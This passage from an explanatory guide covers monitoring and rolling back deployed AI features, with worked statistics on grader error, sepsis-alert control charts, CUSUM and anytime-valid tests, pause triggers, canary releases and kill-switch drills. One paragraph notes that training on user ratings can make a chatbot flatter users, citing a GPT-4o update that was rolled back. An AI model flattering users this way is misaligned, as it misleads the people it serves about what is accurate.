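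A simple check is to count deteriorations among all patients, flagged or not. In the example, treatment lowers the total from 50 to 30. If the model broke and began flagging patients at random, its predictive value would also fall, but the total would rise back towards 50. The season and the mix of patients also affect the total, so a rise is a reason to investigate further but doesn't prove that the model has broken.

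### Grading a language model's answers

A summary of a consultation can be accurate in one paragraph and misleading in the next, so it can't be scored simply as right or wrong, as a sepsis prediction eventually can. Developers therefore grade samples of text, often against a rubric that lists what a good answer to a particular case should contain.

Expert grading is expensive. Twenty clinicians spent 919 hours on rubrics for 823 Hyperscribe cases, and Shah and colleagues estimate that each accepted rubric cost about $29.50, compared with $0.02 for one written by a language model. Developers can reuse a rubric to test new versions of the feature on the same case, but not to grade new consultations. The clinicians also found it hard to write criteria for treatment plans, so rubrics may be weakest for the part of the record where a mistake could matter most.

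Using a second language model as a grader makes it practical to check far more answers. *Large language models require a new form of oversight* (2025) attributes the growing use of model graders to the shortage of validated measures and known right answers, but notes that many qualities still need human review. It also recommends monitoring an ability, such as summarising, across all the features that use the same model. A weakness that produces one bad summary in each of ten departments is easier to notice when someone reviews all ten together.

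A grader's mistakes can hide a change in a chatbot's error rate. Suppose a grader catches 80% of the chatbot's wrong answers but also marks 10% of the right ones as wrong. The table shows the grader's results for 1,000 answers.

| True error rate | Wrong answers it catches | Right answers it marks as wrong | Reported error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 40 | 95 | 13.5% |
| 10% | 80 | 90 | 17.0% |

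The chatbot's errors have doubled, but the reported rate has risen by only about a quarter. If s is the share of wrong answers the grader catches and f is the share of right answers it marks as wrong, the developer can correct the figure with

true error rate = (reported rate − f) / (s − f).

To estimate s and f, people have to grade a random sample of the same answers, and do so again whenever the grader changes. If an update to the grader halved f to 5%, the first reported rate would fall from 13.5% to about 8.8% even if the chatbot had not improved. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) recommends tracking the grader's version and revalidating it periodically. It also warns that graders may apply outdated medical criteria or work less well for some groups of patients.

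The correction fails for mistakes that the grader shares with the model, unless the human graders' sample includes enough of them. If the model and the grader both learned a swimming pool's old opening time, the grader will mark "9 a.m." as correct every time. A grader from a different developer may share fewer mistakes, but it may have learned from many of the same web pages. Giving the grader the pool's current timetable would be a better fix.

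User ratings are a biased measure of accuracy because people who don't know the right answer can judge only how the reply reads. A flattering answer may get a higher rating than a correct one that contradicts the user. Training on such ratings can make the problem worse, as happened with the GPT-4o update that OpenAI rolled back. Ratings are still useful for judging tone and convenience. Better ways to check accuracy are to ask users what they had to correct, or to compare an AI-drafted note with the version the doctor signed.

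### How much monitoring happens

In a 2024 survey of US hospitals, 79% of those using predictive AI reported evaluating or monitoring at least some of their models after introducing them, and about 58% did so for all or most. Another 18% didn't know. The question covered both one-off evaluations and continuous monitoring, so fewer than 79% may monitor continuously. Only about half of the invited hospitals responded.

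Manufacturers seem to plan for monitoring much less often. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites a review that found only 9% of AI healthcare tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had a plan for surveillance after release. The two figures are compatible because one covers hospitals and the other covers products. Together they suggest that much of the work falls to hospitals, which often can't examine how the products they buy work. The Institute for Healthcare Improvement (IHI) observes that most health systems don't yet have the staff or money to monitor comprehensively, especially for outcomes such as deaths and readmissions.

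Rao and colleagues based their NIST report, which covers AI in general, on 87 papers and three workshops held in 2025. They sort monitoring into six kinds, which check whether a system works as intended, runs reliably, serves its users well, resists attack, follows the rules and benefits society. They found no trusted common standards for methods or tools. Workshop participants lacked agreed baselines for normal performance and good data on correct answers, and they had trouble combining logs from systems spread over many computers. Human reviewers also struggle to keep up as the number of users grows.

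Some gaps arise because nobody sees the whole system. A developer may not know how customers use its model, while a customer may not know what data trained it or when it changed. Privacy law and trade secrets limit what they can tell each other, and companies have little incentive to publish their incidents. Questions about users, such as how their behaviour changes as they get used to a system, made up a larger share of the workshop comments than of the literature, which suggests that researchers have neglected these questions.

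These findings are a list of problems that practitioners and researchers raised, so they don't show how common each problem is. The literature search ended in June 2025, and tools have changed since. One participant complained that it was unclear what the plan was once someone had detected an anomaly.

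## Setting the threshold for a pause

Monitoring protects people only if it leads to action, so a trigger has to name a measurement, a limit and the step to take when the measurement crosses that limit. Teams should agree on all three before launch, because they will have little time to debate them in a crisis, and the people who built or bought the feature may be slow to accept that it has failed.

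### Four kinds of trigger

| Trigger | Example for a sepsis model | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute floor | Pause if the model catches fewer than 65% of cases | A good model that gets much worse but stays above the floor |
| Fall from baseline | Review if sensitivity drops 5 points below its level at launch | A model that was poor from the start |
| Single severe event | Pause if a software fault hides an alert and the patient dies | Frequent small errors |
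| Workload limit | Pause if alerts exceed what nurses can answer in a shift | A model that wrongly stays silent |

A single event can justify a pause because severe failures are too rare to measure as a rate. Suppose a manufacturer expects its insulin pump software to give a dangerous overdose once in 10 million doses, and one happens within the first 100,000. If the estimate were right, the chance of an overdose this early would be about 1%, so the estimate is probably wrong. The rule for pausing has to define which events count. Otherwise staff may spend weeks debating whether the software caused the harm while the software keeps running.

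A workload limit depends on the staff as much as on the model. Staff may be able to handle 40 alerts on a quiet ward but not during an epidemic, even if every alert is correct.

### The pause at the University of Michigan

Epic's sepsis model scores patients from 0 to 100, and the University of Michigan's hospital sent an alert at a score of 6 or more. In April 2020, three to four weeks after admitting its first COVID-19 patient, the hospital paused the alerts because nurses reported getting too many. Karandeep Singh, who headed the hospital's clinical AI committee, said alerts had reached levels that "felt untenable" (Piatek, in *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike*).

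Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues, including Singh, call the alerts spurious in a 2021 letter, *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*. They blame dataset shift, a mismatch between the data used to develop a model and the data it now receives. In their view, the pandemic changed the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis.

Wong and colleagues, whose study Singh also co-wrote, are more cautious. They counted alerts at 24 hospitals in four health systems but did not measure how many were right. They compared the week starting 21 days before each hospital's first COVID-19 case with the week starting 21 days after it. The share of patients with an alert on a given day rose from 9% to 21%. The number of patients fell by 35%, but daily alerts rose by 43%, from 953 to 1,363.

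Hospitals had cancelled elective surgery, which left them with sicker patients on average, but this explains only part of the increase. Before the pandemic, the 24 hospitals had a total of about 921 alerts a day. Even if none of the absent patients would have triggered an alert, 921 alerts among the remaining 6,634 patients would be a rate of 13.9%. The actual rate was 20.5%, so the patients in hospital must have triggered more alerts than before, either because they were sicker or because COVID-19 triggered false sepsis alerts.

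More alerts do not prove lower accuracy. *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier work in which the model ranked patients with COVID-19 about as well as those without it, despite a large difference in alerts. This weakens the dataset-shift explanation but doesn't rule it out, because the model could have become poorly calibrated for COVID-19 patients while still ranking them as well as before.

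The workload was a good reason to act in either case. Wong and colleagues note that even accurate alerts can disrupt care when resources are short, and that hospitals had designed their responses for bacterial sepsis. Michigan might have tried a higher alert threshold first, since Epic suggested a range of 5 to 8. But a small increase may not have been enough when alerts per patient had more than doubled.

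Michigan paused the model, although Finlayson and colleagues say that the committee decided to "decommission" it. Michigan was using the alerts again by the time it publicised the 24-hospital study, and *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* shows that it kept the first version until it switched to the second in late 2024. Neither the letter nor the 24-hospital study gives a date or a condition for the model's return.

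### What tests of the Epic model found

An absolute performance floor could have stopped the sepsis model before the pandemic. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, published in 2021, covers 38,455 hospital stays at Michigan between December 2018 and October 2019. The model sent alerts for 18% of hospitalised patients but missed 1,709 of the 2,552 stays with sepsis, according to NHLBI's *Widely used sepsis prediction tool is less effective than Michigan doctors thought*. Its AUROC was 0.63, below the developer's estimates of about 0.77 to 0.83. A trigger based on a fall from baseline would not have helped, because the model already performed this poorly at baseline.

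Kamran and colleagues later examined 77,582 stays at the same hospital and showed how much the result depends on which predictions count.

| Predictions included | AUROC | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Before staff ordered tests or treatment for sepsis | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

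The model used antibiotic orders as an input, so it was partly detecting that doctors already suspected sepsis. Before they suspected it, the model was no better than chance. In hindsight, the 2020 pause probably did patients little harm. The table also shows that the same model would pass or fail a 65% sensitivity minimum depending on how the hospital wrote the rule.

The second version, released in 2022, did better than the first in the study of four health systems, with an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92 compared with 0.65 to 0.84. But staff would have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts to catch one case of sepsis that would begin within 12 hours. The score needed to catch 60% of cases ranged from 14 at Michigan to 37 at Emory in Atlanta, so one hospital's threshold may be wrong for another. In *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, Malcom reports on a study of nine hospitals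 in which the first version did worse where sepsis, cancer and multiple illnesses were more common.

In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) evaluated the second version at three Massachusetts hospitals. When they used each patient's highest score, the AUROC was 0.86, with about 6 false alerts for each true one. When they scored predictions hour by hour, the AUROC was 0.62, with about 24 false alerts for each true one. It fell to 0.53 when they simulated muting alerts for eight hours after each one, a common way to reduce workload. Tuning the model to local patients, which they had not done, would probably have improved these results.

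A model's measured performance also depends on how sepsis is defined. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) ran a locally trained second version silently at another health system and got AUROCs from 0.85 to 0.94 under three common definitions. They checked weekly for more than five months and found no drift. A hospital that changed its definition could mistake the resulting change in AUROC for drift, so a trigger for a pause should fix the definition, the time window and whether it counts patients or predictions.

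Workload can also make a model ineffective while it is still in use. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* reports that staff at one major health system acknowledged only 13% of the Epic model's alerts in 2023. A threshold based on the share of alerts that staff acknowledge would catch this.

### A control chart for the alert rate

A control chart separates ordinary variation from a change worth investigating. The operator calculates a normal rate from a stable period, then sets a limit some distance above it. For a share of patients, the usual upper limit is

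p + 3√(p(1 − p)/n)

where p is the normal rate and n is the number of patients. The square root is the standard deviation, or sigma, which is the typical size of chance variation, so this is a three-sigma limit.

Wong and colleagues published weekly figures from which such a chart can be drawn. Over the eight weeks before the first COVID-19 case, 9.03% of patients generated an alert on a given day. The next table compares later weeks with limits for all 24 hospitals together and for an invented hospital that always has 300 patients and the same alert rates. The last column shows a second method, explained below.

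| Week starting | Alerts per day, 24 hospitals | Alert rate | Limit, 24 hospitals | Limit, 300 patients | CUSUM, 300 patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day 0 | 921 | 9.4% | 9.9% | 14.0% | 0 |
| Day 7 | 911 | 10.6% | 10.0% | 14.0% | 0.4 |
| Day 14 | 1,042 | 15.2% | 10.1% | 14.0% | 3.7 |
| Day 21 | 1,363 | 20.5% | 10.1% | 14.0% | 10.1 |

The pooled chart raises an alarm in the week starting on day 7, at least a week before Michigan's pause. The 300-patient hospital gets its first alarm a week later, because chance variation is larger with fewer patients. Hospitals that share data can therefore detect a common problem sooner, as long as it affects them at the same time.

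A workload limit would have reacted later than the pooled chart. In the week from day 7, the alert rate was already unusual, but the number of alerts was slightly below normal because the hospitals had fewer patients. A limit set at 25% above the usual number would not have fired until the week from day 21. The alert rate is better than the number of alerts for detecting a change in the model or its patients, but worse for judging whether staff can cope.

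These limits are only illustrative. The formula treats patients as independent, but many stay for several days and may trigger alerts repeatedly. In the eight baseline weeks, the pooled rate varied about one and a half times as much as the formula predicts. A limit based on that observed variation would be about 10.3%, still below the 10.6% in the week from day 7. A hospital should calculate its limits from the variation in its own past weeks.

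### Small changes that last

A control chart tests each week separately, so it is slow to detect a small change that persists. A cumulative sum, or CUSUM, adds up the evidence from successive weeks. Each week, the operator calculates how many sigmas the rate is above normal, subtracts an allowance for chance and adds the result to a running total. If the total falls below zero, the operator resets it to zero.

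With an allowance of 0.5 and an alarm limit of 5, the 300-patient hospital's CUSUM signals in the week starting on day 21, a week after its control chart. The jump was so large that the chart could detect it from one week's data. The CUSUM is better at detecting smaller changes. If the alert rate rose to 10.6% and stayed there, each week would be about 0.95 sigma above normal. After subtracting the allowance, the CUSUM would grow by about 0.45 a week and pass 5 in the twelfth week, though chance would make it somewhat faster or slower.

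The next table shows how long a control chart at the same hospital would take, assuming independent patients and weeks.

| Chart limit | Average time between false alarms | Average time to detect a lasting rise to 10.6% |
|---|---|---|
| Two sigma (12.3%) | 46 weeks | 7 weeks |
| Three sigma (14.0%) | 6 years | 26 weeks |
| Four sigma (15.7%) | 124 years | 4 years |

A stricter limit reduces false alarms but leaves a real fault undetected for longer. The CUSUM detects this rise in less than half the time the three-sigma chart takes, and it would also give fewer false alarms. But it reacts more slowly to a sudden, large change, so a hospital can reasonably run both.

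The best limit depends on how much harm false alarms and late detection each do. If a real fault occurs about once every two years, lowering the limit from three sigma to two adds about two false alarms over that time and detects the fault 19 weeks sooner. That is worthwhile if an alarm only leads to an afternoon's review, but perhaps not if it switches off a useful model for a month. A hospital can therefore use the lower limit to start a review and the higher one to start a pause.

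*KAISEN* (2026) compares CUSUM limits of 4, 6 and 8 sigma in 48 test runs on clinical risk models and recommends no default. It advises choosing an acceptable rate of false alarms in advance and calibrating the limit on the hospital's own data. In one group of patients, the 8-sigma limit produced no false alarms, but *KAISEN* warns that a limit this high may let a degraded model keep scoring patients while the evidence builds up.

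### Why repeated checks cause false alarms

If a team runs an ordinary statistical test with a 5% false-alarm rate every day for 30 days, using fresh data each time, the chance of at least one false alarm is 79% (1 − 0.95³⁰). Checking the same growing dataset every day raises the risk more slowly, because each check reuses earlier data, but the risk still ends up well above 5%.

Repeating a test designed for a single use can raise the risk of a false alarm. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021) showed this in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, using simulated data whose distribution never changed. A test with a 10% error rate kept to that rate when they applied it once, at a sample size chosen in advance. When they repeated it as the data grew to 1,000 observations, the share of simulations with a false alarm quickly exceeded 10%.

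Practical monitoring tools can also raise false alarms. *Who Drifted* (2026) tested ways to detect changes in a language model that grades other models' answers. A common test that compares recent results with earlier ones raised a false alarm in 75% of the unchanged data streams from one dataset and 67% of those from another.

One remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted error among the checks. With 30 checks and a total error of 5%, each check gets about 0.17%. *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf* (2026) found that this substantially reduced false alarms for three drift detectors over 30 days, but also made them less sensitive to real changes. The correction is too strict when checks share most of their data, because it treats each one as a separate chance of error.

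### Tests that stay valid at every check

An anytime-valid test limits the chance of ever giving a false alarm, however often someone checks the results. It works like a series of bets against the claim that the model is still good enough. Suppose the acceptable error rate is 5%. The test starts with 1 unit of money and multiplies it by 2 after each wrong answer and by 0.947 after each right one. If the error rate really is 5%, the average multiplier is 0.05 × 2 + 0.95 × 0.947, or about 1, so the bets make no money on average.

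A bettor who starts with 1 unit of money and has no advantage has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20 units. An operator who raises an alarm when the money reaches 20 therefore has at most a 5% chance of ever raising a false alarm. The money reaches 20 after about 145 cases on average if the error rate is 10% from the start, and after about 31 if it is 20%.

This simple version is slow to raise an alarm after a long period of good performance, because the money tends to shrink while the error rate is 5%. After 1,000 cases at that rate, it would typically take about 800 extra cases at a 10% error rate just to recover the losses. As a solution, Podkopaev and Ramdas describe starting a new test at every case and raising an alarm when any of the tests does. The CUSUM's reset to zero has a similar purpose.

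Restarting weakens the guarantee. If each test has a false-alarm probability of δ, the average time to a false alarm is at least 1/δ cases, so a δ of 5% guarantees an average of only 20 cases. To guarantee an average of 1,000 cases, the operator has to set δ at 0.1% and raise the alarm when the money reaches 1,000, which takes about 330 cases at a 10% error rate. The operator still has to balance false alarms against delay, but can do so knowingly.

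Podkopaev and Ramdas also want tests to ignore harmless changes in the data. Their method raises an alarm when

lower bound on current error > upper bound on original error + tolerance

The bounds allow for chance, and the tolerance is the increase the operator will accept. The same approach can test for a fixed floor, such as accuracy below 80%. In experiments with distorted pictures of handwritten digits, only one type of distortion, moving the digits within the picture, consistently did enough harm to trigger an alarm. This change would hardly affect a person's ability to read the digits.

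Because the bounds are cautious, the alarm can miss a real decline. Suppose a model made errors on 10% of its original test cases, the upper bound on its error rate is 12.5% and the tolerance is 5 points. The alarm then requires strong evidence that the error rate is above 17.5%. A rise to 16% would almost never trigger it, even though the intended limit is 15%. Testing the original model on more cases would narrow this gap. The method also needs correct answers for at least some live cases, so any delay in getting them delays the alarm.

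Later methods extend the idea. Conformal martingales use the ranking behind conformal prediction to place imaginary bets on how unusual each new case looks, and the winnings grow over a long run of unusual cases. *WATCH* (2025) uses a weighted version that adapts to mild changes in the inputs, raises an alarm for harmful ones and helps identify the cause. *When Your Model Stops Working* (2026) applies anytime-valid testing to calibration. The method in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) is meant to detect harmful shifts sooner while still controlling false alarms.

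An anytime-valid method can bring a large practical gain. In the tests of AI graders, one such method raised false alarms in about 3% of unchanged streams and detected between 83% and 100% of the real changes. The operator still has to choose the tolerance, which depends on how much harm they are prepared to accept.

### Fixed floors and decisions in AEGIS

*AEGIS* (Afdideh, Astaraki and colleagues, 2026) turns several triggers into a procedure for medical models that developers keep retraining. At each update, the framework checks whether the new model is fit for release and, separately, whether the model already in use is still safe. The new model gets the first decision in this list whose condition it meets. The numbers come from a demonstration with a sepsis model.

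| Decision on the new model | Main condition in the demonstration |
|---|---|
| Reject | Sensitivity below 65% |
| Clinical review | Sensitivity below 66%, specificity below 60%, or sensitivity more than 1.5 points below the first approved model's |
| Conditional approval | Between 30% and 70% of monitored inputs have shifted, or there is a concern about fairness or explainability |
| Approve | None of the above |

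Any of these decisions can come with an alarm about the model in use. The alarm fires if sensitivity on new data falls below 65% or drops 2 to 3 percentage points below the model's earlier result, or if more than 90% of the inputs have shifted. Rejection with an alarm is the most serious combination, because the current model may be unsafe and no replacement is ready.

The researchers ran 11 rounds of updates on data from 20,336 patients, and designed the later rounds to produce each decision.

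| Round | Data added | Sensitivity | Inputs shifted | Decision | Alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–5 | Patients from one hospital | 72–75% | 0% | Approve | No |
| 6 | Half from a second hospital | 81% | 41% | Conditional approval | No |
| 7 | First hospital again | 70.2% | 0% | Clinical review | No |
| 8 | 100 heavily distorted records | 69.7% | 100% | Approve | Yes |
| 9 | First hospital again | 82% | 3% | Approve | No |
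| 10 | 25,000 corrupted records | 43% | 100% | Reject | Yes |

Round 8 appears to break a rule of the AEGIS framework. Round 7 went to clinical review because its sensitivity was 2.1 points below the first model's 72.3%. Round 8's was 2.6 points below, but AEGIS approved it. The rules also don't cover a shift in 80% of inputs, which is too large for conditional approval and too small for an alarm. Before relying on a set of triggers, developers should test it with values on both sides of every limit.

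The threshold also depends on a small number of patients. The fixed test set had 4,067 patients. If about 9% had sepsis, as in the first training set, the 1.5-point tolerance corresponds to only five or six patients, and the review in round 7 depended on about eight. Afdideh and colleagues recommend confidence intervals instead of simple cut-offs when a sample has fewer than about 500 cases. For a limit on sensitivity, the relevant count is the number of patients with sepsis, which was probably below 500 here.

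They say all their thresholds are illustrative and that real ones need a formal risk assessment. They based the 65% floor on published reviews of sepsis models. The first Epic model would have failed it at Michigan. But a hospital can raise sensitivity by lowering the alert threshold, so this floor also needs a limit on false alerts. If 5% of patients have sepsis, a model with 66% sensitivity and 60% specificity would clear both of those limits and still produce more than 11 false alerts for each true one. The demonstration had no workload limit, the kind of trigger that mattered most to Michigan's nurses.

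## Carrying out a rollback and returning to service

A trigger is useful only if someone can take the faulty version out of use quickly and safely. Before release, the team therefore keeps the old version ready to run, plans a staged rollout, names the people who may stop the feature and practises stopping it. After a failure, the team reverts the feature, holds off other changes, investigates and then restores the service.

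### Keeping the old version runnable

A rollback requires more than a saved copy of the old model, because the feature also depends on its thresholds and the code that prepares its inputs. A feature that uses a language model also depends on its prompt (the developer's standing instructions), the documents it searches and the other software it calls. Suppose a city rewrites its chatbot's prompt to suit a new model. If the new model fails and the city restores only the old one, the old model will run with the new prompt, a combination nobody has tested. It is safer to save all these parts under one version number and restore them together.

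The Digital Transformation Agency's *Australian Government AI technical standard* (2025) requires government agencies to keep track of model versions and advises them to set up ways of returning to earlier ones. It also calls for them to understand how automatic model updates would affect a live system and whether they can turn those updates off. An agency that builds a feature on an outside company's model should check this early, because the provider may retire the version it would want to restore.

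Even a complete copy of the old version can stop working if a database it uses changes format. A team can detect this before a rollback by regularly running the copy on a sample of current cases, without showing anyone the results.

### Releasing in stages

A canary release limits the harm a bad version can do by sending it only a small share of cases at first. If a new version makes a serious error on 2% of cases and a hospital handles 2,000 cases a day, a full release would harm up to 40 patients a day. Sending the new version only 5% of cases would reduce this to at most 2. The Digital Transformation Agency requires phased release, and suggests splitting traffic between versions or starting with a subset of users.

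A small canary release can easily miss a rare fault. The table shows the chance that the fault appears at least once.

| Share of cases with the fault | 300 cases | 900 cases | 3,000 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 95% | over 99% | over 99% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 26% | 59% | 95% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 3% | 9% | 26% |

A canary release catches a fault only if the fault appears during the release and someone recognises it. Finding no faults is therefore good evidence against common faults but weak evidence against rare ones, so the team still needs to be able to roll back after the full release.

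### Who may stop the feature

Whoever notices a serious fault at night may not be the person who bought the feature, so the team should give the authority to stop it to a role that is filled on every shift. One person should be able to stop the feature, even if restarting it requires several people to agree, because an unnecessary stop usually does little harm if the fallback works. But with a feature like an insulin pump's automatic mode, the person who stops it must also make sure that the user still gets insulin.

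The Australian standard requires operators to understand when, why and how to intervene. In June 2026, the Digital Transformation Agency (2026) added guidance so that authorised staff can pause or stop AI agents, which are systems that plan and carry out tasks with some independence. The guidance requires humans to be accountable for an agent's decisions and recommends documented paths for escalating problems. It also calls for minimum technical requirements for kill switches, which are controls that disable a system quickly.

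Staff need working access as well as permission. Cloudflare, whose network carries traffic for many websites, protects its internal systems with its own products, so a network failure could lock engineers out of the tools they needed to repair it. Only a handful of people had emergency access. Cloudflare has since built backup access to 18 key services.

### Rehearsing the stop

On 5 December 2025, Cloudflare caused an outage by using a kill switch (Cloudflare, 2025). Its engineers had used the switch many times and followed the standard procedure, but they had never used it on this type of rule, and doing so exposed a programming error that had gone unnoticed for years. For about 25 minutes, the outage affected websites that accounted for 28% of the web traffic Cloudflare handles.

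The switch sent its change to the whole network within seconds. That speed is useful in an emergency, but the engineers were only turning off an internal testing tool that was not affecting customers, so they could have done it gradually. A team that has both a fast and a slow way to disable something should keep the fast one for urgent faults and rehearse it on every type of component the team may have to stop.

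In April 2026, Cloudflare held a drill with more than 200 staff. A hospital could run a smaller one by switching off its sepsis alerts on one ward for an hour, with extra nurses present. The hospital should measure how long the alerts take to stop, how long staff take to find out and how long the usual checks take to resume.

### Reverting, holding and investigating

The Digital Transformation Agency's *Statement 36* recommends automatic rollback to the last stable version for critical failures that the agency has defined in advance. For all other failures, people analyse the problem and decide what to do. This division is sensible because software can detect a crash or a flood of error messages, but people need to work out why accuracy has fallen. The cause might be the new version, faulty data or a change in patients, and a rollback would fix only the first.

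Reverting a feature can take time. OpenAI needed about 24 hours to return ChatGPT to the earlier version of GPT-4o. An operator may need to pause the feature during the rollback.

After reverting, the team should hold off on unrelated changes so that it can tell which change caused the fault. It should also keep the faulty version, its inputs and its logs. A rollback doesn't correct outputs the faulty version has already produced. If an AI scribe has put the wrong medicines in patients' charts, the errors will stay there until someone finds them. Finding them is much easier if the software recorded which version wrote each entry.

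### The Retrain-Alert-Rollback framework

Sadeghian and colleagues developed Retrain-Alert-Rollback, a set of rules for choosing between retraining a model, alerting staff and rolling back. The rules are for models that handle a steady stream of cases and receive the correct answers later. The system retrains the model only when three conditions, called gates, hold at the same time.

| Gate | Condition in the main experiments | Purpose |
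|---|---|---|
| Drift | A statistical detector has signalled a change | Avoid retraining when nothing has changed |
| Labels | At least 70% of the training window has correct answers | Avoid training on too few cases |
| Degradation | Accuracy has fallen by at least 5 percentage points | Ignore changes that do little harm |

The training window covers up to 2,700 cases from after the estimated start of the drift, so the label gate requires 1,890 labelled cases. Because labels arrive 800 cases late, retraining can't begin until about 2,690 cases after the drift starts. To measure degradation, the system compares recent accuracy with accuracy before the drift, leaving out the last 200 cases before the estimated start. Detectors react late, so those cases may already show the change.

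If the detector has signalled a change but another gate fails, the system alerts staff and keeps the current model running. It can still retrain the model later if enough labels arrive. If the detector has not signalled a change, the system still alerts staff when accuracy slips or the inputs look doubtful.

A retrained model then goes through a two-stage canary release. It first gets 20% of the cases, until 300 of them have labels. Next, it gets all the cases until another 600 have labels, while the old model makes predictions in the background for comparison. If the labels stop arriving, the system rolls back instead of keeping an unchecked model. Three other problems can cause a rollback.

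| Cause of rollback | Sign | Hold on retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Worse than the old model | Accuracy is lower by more than a set margin | Soft |
| Corrupted data | Inputs stay far outside their usual range, go missing or freeze at one value | Hard |
| No skill | Accuracy is below that of always guessing the most common answer | Soft |

The last check is needed because drift may have made the old model so bad that even a broken new one can beat it.

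A soft hold lasts for 1,500 cases. The system can end it early if accuracy falls very sharply, enough labels are available, the inputs are clean and a minimum time has passed. A hard hold has no such exception and ends after 200 clean cases in a row, or after 5,000 cases at most. Checking whether cases are clean requires no labels, so the hold can end soon after an engineer repairs the data.

The framework excludes corrupted cases from the drift detector, but the model still makes predictions for them. If a hospital's temperature feed has switched to Fahrenheit, the hospital should also make the model abstain on the affected patients.

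### The promotion test

To replace the old model for good, the new one must also pass a test at the end of the second stage. The test ignores cases that both models got right or both got wrong. It counts the cases that only the new model got right as wins and those that only the old model got right as losses, and calculates

z = (wins − losses) / √(wins + losses).

Suppose the new model wins 30 cases and loses 20, and the models do equally well on the other 550. Then z is 10/√50, or 1.41, which exceeds the framework's threshold of 1 but not the conventional one-sided threshold of 1.64. If the models were equally good, each would have an even chance of winning each of the 50 cases where they differ, and the new model would win at least 30 of them about 10% of the time. With 31 wins and 19 losses, z would be 1.70, which exceeds both thresholds.

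A model that misses the bar but does not do badly enough for a rollback is discarded, and the old one stays. Even with the low bar, a test on 600 cases can reliably detect only a difference of about 2 to 3 percentage points, depending on how often the models disagree. Detecting a 1-point difference takes thousands of cases.

### How the framework performed

Sadeghian and colleagues compared the framework with six other policies on 13 data streams. Eight were unaltered real streams, including electricity prices, weather and flight delays, and five were real streams with added drift or corruption. Each policy scored one point for each correct prediction and lost points for each retraining, alert and rollback.

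When each retraining was weighted the same as one wrong prediction, a policy of retraining on a schedule or at every drift signal had the best or joint best score on every stream. With that weighting, removing the canary release from the framework raised its score on 11 of the 13 streams, lowered it on one and left one unchanged. It also removed all the rollbacks, since they can happen only during a canary release.

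The canary release often rejected new models that would have helped. On a forest-cover data stream, the full framework scored about 4% lower than the version without the canary release, and retrained about 61 times per run instead of 99.

The framework also performed worse where rollback should have been most useful. On a stream with corruption too subtle for the input checks to detect, it rolled back after the corruption began in 22 of 30 runs, but it scored about 8% below the policy of retraining at every drift signal, partly because the label gate lets it train on fewer cases than the other policies.

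The evidence for two kinds of hold is limited. In the planned test, neither the framework nor a version with one fixed hold was locked when the real drift arrived, so the researchers couldn't compare them. They then built a stream in which corruption ended shortly before a real drift. The hard hold ended in time in all 30 runs, while the fixed hold blocked retraining in all 30. Accuracy was 67% with the hard hold and 62% with the fixed hold. This shows that separate holds can help, but not how often they would.

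### When caution paid

On four streams, the framework beat retraining on a schedule, retraining at every drift signal and never retraining, as long as the cost of retraining fell within a certain range.

| Stream | Cost of one retraining, in wrong predictions |
|---|---|
| Electricity, with corruption and then drift added | 41 to 1,013 |
| Forest cover | 146 to 1,706 |
| Forest cover, with gradual drift added | 162 to 1,984 |
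| Electricity, with sudden drift added | 237 to 961 |

Retraining freely was better below these ranges, and doing nothing was better above them. Of the other nine streams, four had no such range and five gave unclear results. The study doesn't establish what retraining costs in practice, though a medical model that needs weeks of expert checking after each retraining could plausibly fall within these ranges.

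A cautious process also needs time between changes. A full cycle of collecting labels, retraining and completing both canary stages takes about 6,400 cases, which would be just over three days for a feature with 2,000 cases a day but about nine weeks for one with 100. When retraining required few resources, the framework did better than retraining at every drift signal on two of the three streams where changes were far enough apart. Where changes came too fast, it did worse on three of four streams and about the same on the other. This evidence is only suggestive, because there were few streams and the framework did worse on one of the two it had won when a different type of model was used.

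The scores count every error equally, which may undervalue caution where some errors are severe. Suppose a canary release on a brain-scan model delays good updates, causing 100 extra false alarms, but blocks one bad update that would have missed 10 bleeds. If every error counts equally, the canary release causes 90 more errors than it prevents. If a missed bleed does as much harm as 50 false alarms, the canary release prevents five times as much harm as it causes.

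Weighting errors can also favor updating sooner, because a delayed update might have caught more bleeds. The promotion test itself uses plain accuracy. If the new model's 30 wins were avoided false alarms and its 20 losses were missed bleeds, it would pass the test despite being much worse for patients. A hospital that adopts the framework should put its own weights into both the score and the test.

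### When a rollback fails

A rollback does not help when the problem is a change in patients. Sadeghian and colleagues warn that an automatic rollback can silently restore a model with the faults that led to its retraining, and they advise keeping a person involved where the stakes are high.

Reverting the software doesn't repair bad data either. On 18 November 2025, a database change corrupted a file used by Cloudflare's machine-learning model for detecting bots, and many websites began to return errors. During the outage, engineers moved some services back to an earlier version of the traffic software. This reduced the harm, but the earlier version also mishandled the file and gave all traffic a bot score of zero, so customers who blocked bots could have turned away real visitors (Cloudflare, 2025). For a lasting repair, engineers stopped producing the bad files and restored an earlier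 good one, which they tested before sending it to the whole network.

The most expensive example is a failure at Knight Capital, a US stockbroker, which the SEC, the US securities regulator, describes in its order *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013). The software was an ordinary program that split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to the market, but an AI feature that runs on several servers could fail in the same way.

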